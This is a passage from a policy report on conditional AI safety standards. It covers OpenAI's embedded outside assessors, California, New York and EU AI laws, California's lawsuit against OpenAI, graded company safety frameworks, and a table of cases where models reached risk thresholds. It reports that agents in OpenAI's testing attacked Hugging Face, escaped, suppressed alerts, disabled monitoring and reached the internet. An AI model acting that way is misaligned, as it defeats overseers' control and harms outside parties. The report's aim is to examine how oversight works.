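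That right to describe the restrictions helps readers judge how far to trust a reviewer's conclusion. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did not reward misconduct, but OpenAI withheld the records of a third of the training tasks. Without the right, readers would see the conclusion but not learn that the records were withheld.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter terms. Transluce staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and access to a few models, including at least one that is for internal use only. They can request more access during the work and will report which requests OpenAI declined. They may not publish results about the internal models, which is a serious gap for a conditional standard because a decision to train further usually concerns a model the public has not seen. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's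 board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on them.

OpenAI's protocols also include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which usually means a wait before assessors can take a job with a company they assessed. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This helps keep out a competitor's spy, but a company could also use such a power to exclude its toughest critics.

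Goodfire is the least independent. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make training safer, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so it is poorly placed to judge OpenAI for the public.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve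 OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there is no industry standard for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The restriction on conversations matters more because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, employees who know about them may hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

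Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. A company can nearly always make one of these arguments about its newest training methods. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate case.

The magazine also reports that the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site in total. According to METR's August report on the incident, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in that time, three people working eight hours a day would each have had to read nearly 500 an hour. The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. The new assessments last longer, which may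 matter as much as the depth of access.

Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor might discover that a model misbehaves, but nobody is assigned to judge whether OpenAI should have classified it as Critical or halted its training, which is the central decision under a conditional standard. METR's assignment is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. The pilot is still a real improvement on reviewing a finished report, and OpenAI chose such capable assessors without being required to.

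### Audits and licences

An auditor compares a company's conduct with a written requirement. It is fairly easy to check whether the company ran every test before the date it had set, or whether two people approved each copy of the weights. An auditor cannot check in the same way whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because OpenAI's framework gives no criterion for what is sufficient. The auditor must either accept the company's opinion or substitute another one. Mandatory audits will therefore tend to push standards towards lists of measures.

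If a company picks and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on the whole industry.

Under a voluntary policy, a company can continue training when it can show neither that training is safe nor that it is dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2026. If it needed a licence that required proof that the next training run was safe enough, it could not go ahead on the same evidence.

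Regulators have biases too. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster may lose their career, while few people will blame one who delays a safe model by six months. This may lead regulators to refuse too often, the opposite of the error companies may make. People who think a catastrophe would be irreversible will prefer the regulator's error, but unnecessary refusals would still delay useful medical and scientific work.

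### What the laws require

California came closest to setting a condition on training with SB 1047, a bill that never became law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. The bill would also have barred release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required yearly independent audits from 2026.

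Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would have required certain preparations for every large training run, whatever the previous model's tests had shown, but even this bill set no upper limit on a model's capabilities.

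A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. The company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to use any.

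SB 53 does not itself make training or release conditional on safety, but it does require a company to keep any promise in its framework to stop training at some threshold. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

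New York's RAISE Act also began with a condition on deployment and ended with a duty to publish. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53.

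The European Union's AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including those that arise from development. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is something like a veto over release, though it usually comes after the model has been released.

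A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in more detail than the Act does, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the closest that any text in force comes to a legally backed conditional standard for training. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision.

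| Text | Condition on training | Condition on release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown ability and a safety protocol before training starts | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | For violations that cause harm, 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat |
| SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the framework promises, plus a public report | $1 million per violation |
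| RAISE Act | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the framework promises, plus a public report | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act | A general duty to reduce systemic risk | The same duty, with power to restrict or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The company judges the risk acceptable | The company judges the risk acceptable | None of its own |

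The penalties differ widely. The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, so it would hardly influence a decision about a flagship model. Under the EU Act, the same company could be fined $1.5 billion. The American laws probably work more through publicity, lawsuits by investors and the risk that legislators will respond with stricter laws.

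### When a promise becomes enforceable

Once a law requires a company to keep its promises, each precise promise carries a legal risk. Suppose one company writes that it will halt training within a day if a model reaches a threshold, and another writes that it will take appropriate measures. If both take a month to react, a prosecutor can easily prove that the first broke its promise, while the second can argue that a month was appropriate. A law like SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, unless regulators or courts insist on detail.

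OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The document also serves as a public summary of the framework that the European Code requires. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond the law.

The difference is clearest at the highest level of danger. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical model triggers the duty to halt further development. The Governance Framework defines its top tier for cyberattacks and biological weapons in almost the same way, but its firm rule concerns release. OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies some check on training, but the text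 does not state that development must otherwise stop.

OpenAI has thus put its strongest promise about training, the promise to halt it, in the Preparedness Framework, a document it did not write to satisfy the law. It may have innocent reasons. That document is meant to change as the science develops, and a company that feared a lawsuit over every ambitious sentence might write fewer of them. The European version of its framework may also contain more than the public summary. Still, the halt would be harder to enforce in an American court than if it were in the Governance Framework.

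The law also made OpenAI promise more in some respects, though it did not secure a promise to stop. The Governance Framework sets a far lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI must review the document at least once a year and publish the reasons for material changes.

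Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that companies will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". That is a little harsh, since a company can follow both. But because there are two documents, a reader who wants to know which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce should look at the compliance framework before the better-known policy.

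Legislators could reduce companies' incentive to promise less by setting minimum contents for safety frameworks. A law might require every framework to name the capability levels at which training stops, the evidence needed to resume it, and the person who decides. Companies could still choose cautious wording, but they would have to address all three points.

### California's suit against OpenAI

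On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The legal grounds are much older than any AI law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges in part that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. If a court agrees, a company's public statements about safety could bind it to some degree even if they aren't in a compliance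 document. Splitting the text in two would then protect the company less than it might seem.

Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders requiring better monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. If a court treated each as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, although it might count violations differently. The orders matter far more because they would impose conditions on how OpenAI develops and tests models before release, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does directly.

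According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards.

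Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Seeing this, a company's lawyers may advise it to publish less. Lawmakers could respond by protecting honest safety reports from some uses in court, or by making the reports mandatory, so that withholding them is no longer legally safer. Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem.

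### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Press reports at the time described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It has had some effect, since ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI did not cite Altman's earlier pledge, which is harder to satisfy.

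On 30 November, Amodei proposed going further, with federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits include the waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successors. An agency's power to extend that wait would be the first real, though limited, veto in the American system over a step in development.

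Amodei also addressed two ways a federal law could weaken existing protection. The first is pre-emption, in which Congress could bar states from passing their own AI laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be mostly a minimum, so that California or New York could demand more. The second is protecting companies from liability simply because they complied with AI legislation, and he opposes any rule that would do this. Both points matter for cases like Bonta's, since a law that replaced state powers with a duty to publish could leave the public with fewer ways to challenge a company than it has now.

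Mowshowitz supports all this but doubts that the reports, tests and audits would change a company's decisions. The major laboratories already test their models before release and use outside testers. He asks who would audit a risk report, who would decide what it must contain, and what would happen if it was inadequate. Amodei's essay is an early outline, and a bill would have to specify these things before anyone could tell how much it would restrict a company that wanted to continue training.

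### Capacity, incumbents and foreign developers

A regulator with a veto needs people who can judge a safety argument about the most advanced models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. If five companies each submitted six models a year, and each review took six people four months, as Apollo plans at OpenAI, the reviews would need 720 person-months a year, or 60 full-time experts, which is not an impossibly large number. It would be harder to pay these experts enough, keep their knowledge current and prevent them from going easy on companies that might later hire them.

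Private money can pay for some of this capacity. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But reviewers with deep access become targets for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government agency that held unreleased models or detailed training records would need security as good as the companies' own.

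Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from new competitors. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A licence to train would carry a greater risk of protecting large companies, because they would help define what counts as adequate evidence and might base the definition on what they already do. Exempting companies based on revenue alone would leave a gap, since a new company with little revenue could still have a dangerous model. An exemption based on capability would work better, but someone would then have to test the small companies' models.

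Foreign competition is a bigger problem for conditions on training than for conditions on release. A government can apply a release rule to every model offered in its market, wherever it was trained, as the European Union does, but it cannot license a training run in another country. An American licence would therefore restrict American companies but not Chinese ones, at least until the Chinese models reached American customers. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he would restrict China's access to advanced chips in the meantime. Market rules do little about foreign developers that publish their models' weights, because anyone can download the models without buying them from a company that a regulator could fine.

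## Which companies have adopted a standard, and how strong the texts are

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. A conditional standard needs a capability threshold and a condition for halting development, and only seven of the twelve had written down both. Outside reviewers judge that four of those seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

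### How adoption spread

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was the first such standard. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have signed since. The signatories promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes a requirement to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them.

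| Date | Companies with a published framework |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 |
| May 2024 | 3 |
| End of 2024 | Probably no more than 5 |
| March 2025 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 12 |

The figure for the end of 2024 is an inference. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) summarises an update to the International AI Safety Report. According to the update, the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. If the total was 12, no more than five companies had a framework when the year began. METR counted 12 by March, so at least seven companies published within about three months, around the time of the Paris summit. METR still counted 12 in December.

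All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, but eight other signatories had not published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework at all: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

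The most recent survey, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, covers fewer companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, still listed it as the current edition in early December. Of the nine developers in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none. Adoption among these nine had not changed since METR's December survey.

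The Chinese companies lack a framework, but they have signed domestic commitments and must obey Chinese law. They have not published the level of capability, if any, at which they would stop training. This affects the American companies too, because one capable rival without comparable safeguards may be enough to trigger the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI have written.

### What the texts contain

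METR found nine elements that recur in these policies. The last column follows from its lists of which companies include each one.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
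| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Only six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. This count comes from combining the lists, which METR did not do. Magic, a small American developer of coding models, also had both a threshold and a condition for halting development, so seven policies had both. Cohere's policy had no halting conditions of any kind.

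The policies also covered different dangers. Eleven of the twelve dealt with biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only six covered automated AI research, and one of those, Amazon's, set no condition on development. So at the end of 2025, at most five companies had a policy that could require them to stop training because AI was speeding up AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. It rejected autonomy as a risk category because it considered the research immature.

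These counts show whether a policy contains an element, not how strong the element is. For example, METR counts xAI among the companies with thresholds. But Future of Life Institute researchers found that xAI's numerical limit for biological and chemical risks applies to a model that already has its safeguards, and that xAI does not specify which safeguards it would add if a model exceeded the limit. The limit is therefore more like a quality check on a finished product than a threshold that triggers stricter rules.

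It is harder to count the policies that include outside review, because METR's accountability element, which all twelve have, also covers supervision by a company's own board or staff. Among the five companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic clearly commits to outside review, both of its risk reports and of whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI can bring in outside testers but doesn't have to. The reviewers found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind or xAI and recommended that Meta establish one.

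### How graders score the texts

SaferAI, the French organisation that wants companies to start from a tolerable level of risk, has published the most detailed scores. Stelling and colleagues there assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

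Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would still score only 51 per cent.

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying one another. A framework that combined the best existing governance provisions would score 75 per cent, while the median framework scored 20 per cent. Companies need no scientific breakthrough to appoint an executive risk officer or involve internal auditors, but only Anthropic had documented a position like that of risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. On risk analysis, combining the best provisions would earn only 28 per cent, which suggests that no company has worked out how to do what SaferAI asks.

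The low scores may also mean SaferAI is asking for something companies cannot yet do. The criteria come from SaferAI's own earlier proposal, and every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. A company that thinks nobody can honestly estimate the probability of a catastrophe loses marks just like one that has never considered the question.

G42's third place needs particular caution because SaferAI, the graders' own organisation, helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But even if the grading is honest, that help gives the framework an advantage.

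The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers much more than written policies. It has 37 indicators in six domains, including performance on safety benchmarks, protection of whistleblowers and preparation for existential risks. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and graded companies in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades but kept individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

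The table compares SaferAI's scores with the index for the five companies in both. The index's overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade for safety framework | Index overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two gradings of frameworks rank the companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI scored only one point apart, swap places. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers gave the grades. Those reviewers also graded later texts, including a version of Anthropic's policy from after the February 2026 rewrite, whereas SaferAI had scored the May 2025 version.

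A grader that looks beyond the documents can reach a very different result. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. They attribute the difference to the fact that they graded only written commitments. Meta described its threat scenarios and its monitoring of released models in more detail, while Google's wording left it more discretion. AI Lab Watch also considered practices such as publishing safety research.

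None of these gradings gives much weight to the promise to stop. SaferAI counts a commitment to pause as part of risk analysis, where it shares a quarter of the marks with risk tolerances and thresholds. In the institute's index, Anthropic received the best framework grade even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers valued the framework's detailed definitions, Responsible Scaling Officer and provision for outside review.

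If the reviewers had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a whole letter, from B- to C-, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.17, to 2.49, because frameworks are one of six equally weighted domains. Anthropic would still have come first. A company can therefore weaken its promise to stop with little effect on its ranking, as long as it keeps publishing thorough documents.

In March 2023 the institute itself organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both count towards the grade for sharing information, so they can affect a company's overall score but not the grade for its framework.

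### Whether Anthropic led the others

Anthropic has claimed that its policy led other companies to adopt similar ones. The dates are consistent with this, since OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic. The three policies also shared their main parts.

But the companies could have taken this structure from ARC Evals, now called METR, whose ideas Anthropic had also drawn on. METR describes Anthropic's policy as the first trial of its own concept. On that account, Anthropic's main contribution was to show that a leading company could accept such a policy and carry on with its business. That example may have influenced competitors more than a small research group's proposal could, but the texts would look the same whether or not it did.

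Governments were also pressing for such documents. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI's framework appeared the month after the summit. The timing points more clearly to government pressure for the companies that came later. Most of them still had not published a policy more than a year after Anthropic did, but at least seven published one within a few months of the Paris deadline.

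A comparison with non-signatories also suggests that signing encouraged companies to publish a framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by the end of 2025, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had published none, even though Anthropic's policy was public. This evidence is limited because companies that already planned a framework were probably more willing to sign. The other eight signatories had not published, so a promise made at a summit was not always enough.

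Public and staff pressure probably contributed too, though it is harder to link to particular texts. The institute's open letter came six months before Anthropic's policy and criticised every leading developer, so it could have influenced several of them. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter on pacing AI development, but it came long after the twelve companies had published their texts, so it can't explain why they did.

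Anthropic may have influenced the others indirectly by helping to shape what governments asked for. Williams and Freund say company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly finds that the US state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. The laws then required large developers to publish frameworks, so one that publishes its first in 2026 or later may simply be obeying them.

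Anthropic therefore claims more influence than the evidence supports. It probably made it easier for OpenAI and Google to adopt such policies and for governments to ask for them, but the Seoul commitments and their deadline explain the later policies better than Anthropic's example.

### Changes since February 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop, Williams and Freund feared that if companies copied its stronger commitments, they might also copy its weaker ones. In July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

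Anthropic's February rewrite cannot have caused all of these changes, because OpenAI added its exception for cases where competitors are careless ten months earlier, in April 2025. That was six months after Anthropic had broadened its own exception, and the two have similar conditions. If similar dates and wording are evidence that Anthropic led its competitors towards caution, then this is evidence that it led OpenAI away from caution.

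Meta and Google DeepMind are better test cases because both published new versions within eight weeks of Anthropic's rewrite, Meta on 7 April and Google on 17 April. But both may have started drafting before February, and both had to prepare for American and European legal requirements.

In its earlier framework, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The institute's reviewers judge that Meta has since retreated from its commitment to pause. They also fault Meta for disclosing no specific performance thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions.

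Meta's new text is stricter in other respects. It covers loss of control over AI, which the old one did not. The old framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The new one also counts a model as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, which is an easier test to meet. Meta therefore recognises more situations as dangerous, though if the reviewers are right, its commitment to stop in those situations is weaker than before.

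The reviewers conclude that Google has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. METR had listed the September 2025 version as still containing a condition for halting development. Google may have removed the condition in April, or METR and the reviewers may have judged similar wording differently. The April version also has a lower tier of thresholds, for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, and warning levels slightly below its critical levels.

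xAI weakened its text before Anthropic's rewrite. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI had still not replaced the August text when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

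Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to distinguish a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. A single score can also obscure the difference. If a company adds a danger to its framework and appoints a risk officer but drops its promise to stop, its overall score might rise, even though that promise was what made the framework a conditional standard.

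Government pressure may now lead companies to strengthen what their frameworks say about outside review. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models. If several companies add audits to their frameworks early in 2027, the deadline will be a more likely cause than Anthropic's example.

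## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Between the spring of 2025 and November 2026, AI companies announced at least eight times that a model had reached, or might have reached, a threshold or warning level in their written policies. Only OpenAI, in the case of Astra in August 2026, said it had stopped part of the model's development as a result. Companies also stopped training at other times, mostly after an incident or because they had decided to raise their own standards.

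In the table, "nothing known" means the company announced no halt or delay. Some of these companies may have held back a model for a few weeks without telling anyone.

| Date | Company and model | Trigger | Threshold written beforehand? | What stopped | How long | What let work continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Warning level for cyberattacks | Yes | Nothing known | – | More frequent testing |
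| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Possible biological threshold | Yes | Nothing known | – | ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Possible High in biology | Yes | Nothing known | – | Safeguards at release |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | Unfinished safety tests | No threshold reached | Release | About 3 weeks | Tests finished |
| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Warning level for biological and similar weapons | Yes | Nothing known | – | Extra safeguards |
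| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Possible High in cyberattacks | Yes | Access for outside developers | Not clear | OpenAI's decision |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos | Cyber capabilities | No | General release | About 4 months | A safer version |
| 20 July 2026 | OpenAI, latest models | Attack on Hugging Face | No | RL training and some other uses | 2 weeks for RL | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
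| July to 28 August 2026 | OpenAI, future versions of Astra | The attack, then Astra's possible Critical rating | Partly | Largest RL run | Up to 39 days | New security and safety requirements |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Possible Critical in cyberattacks | Yes | Work below the new security standard, and release | Release began on 3 September | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Not clear | No | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Not clear |
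| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI, most capable models | A model reached the internet | No | RL training and internal use | 11 days | Repairs and new tests |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment | No published one | Release | Permanently | – |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cyberattacks | Yes | Release beyond vetted customers | Continuing | – |
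| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, expected models | AI-research threshold | Yes | Nothing known | – | No duty to stop |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, next flagship | Higher security and safety standards | No published one | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Planned for January |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, new frontier models | Inadequate misuse filters | Not clear | General release | Continuing | – |

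### Thresholds that companies met by adding safeguards

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Testers had found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, as its 2024 policy required, and announced no delay.

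OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology, though it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had been preparing since at least June 2025. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it recalls announcing stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts as its models approached the High threshold.

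The early start helps to explain why no delay followed. In any case, OpenAI's rule for High models mainly governs release.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, but OpenAI held back access for developers building it into their own software, saying it was working to enable this safely. The rating may have delayed this part of the release.

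Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's warning level for cyberattacks in the spring of 2025, and Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the warning level for biological and similar weapons, and Google released it with extra protections. Google announced no delay in either case. Continuing to train was consistent with its policy, because these levels are meant to give early notice.

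The clearest delay of 2025 involved a model that never reached a threshold. In July, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which had been due the following week, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* notes that this was the second postponement that summer. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late, after fine-tuning a copy to be as dangerous as possible and concluding that it was still below the High threshold. The framework may have contributed to the delay by giving OpenAI a question to answer before a release it could not reverse.

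### OpenAI's summer stops

OpenAI's first known halt in training followed the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

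OpenAI also stopped using frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. RL training on the latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks.

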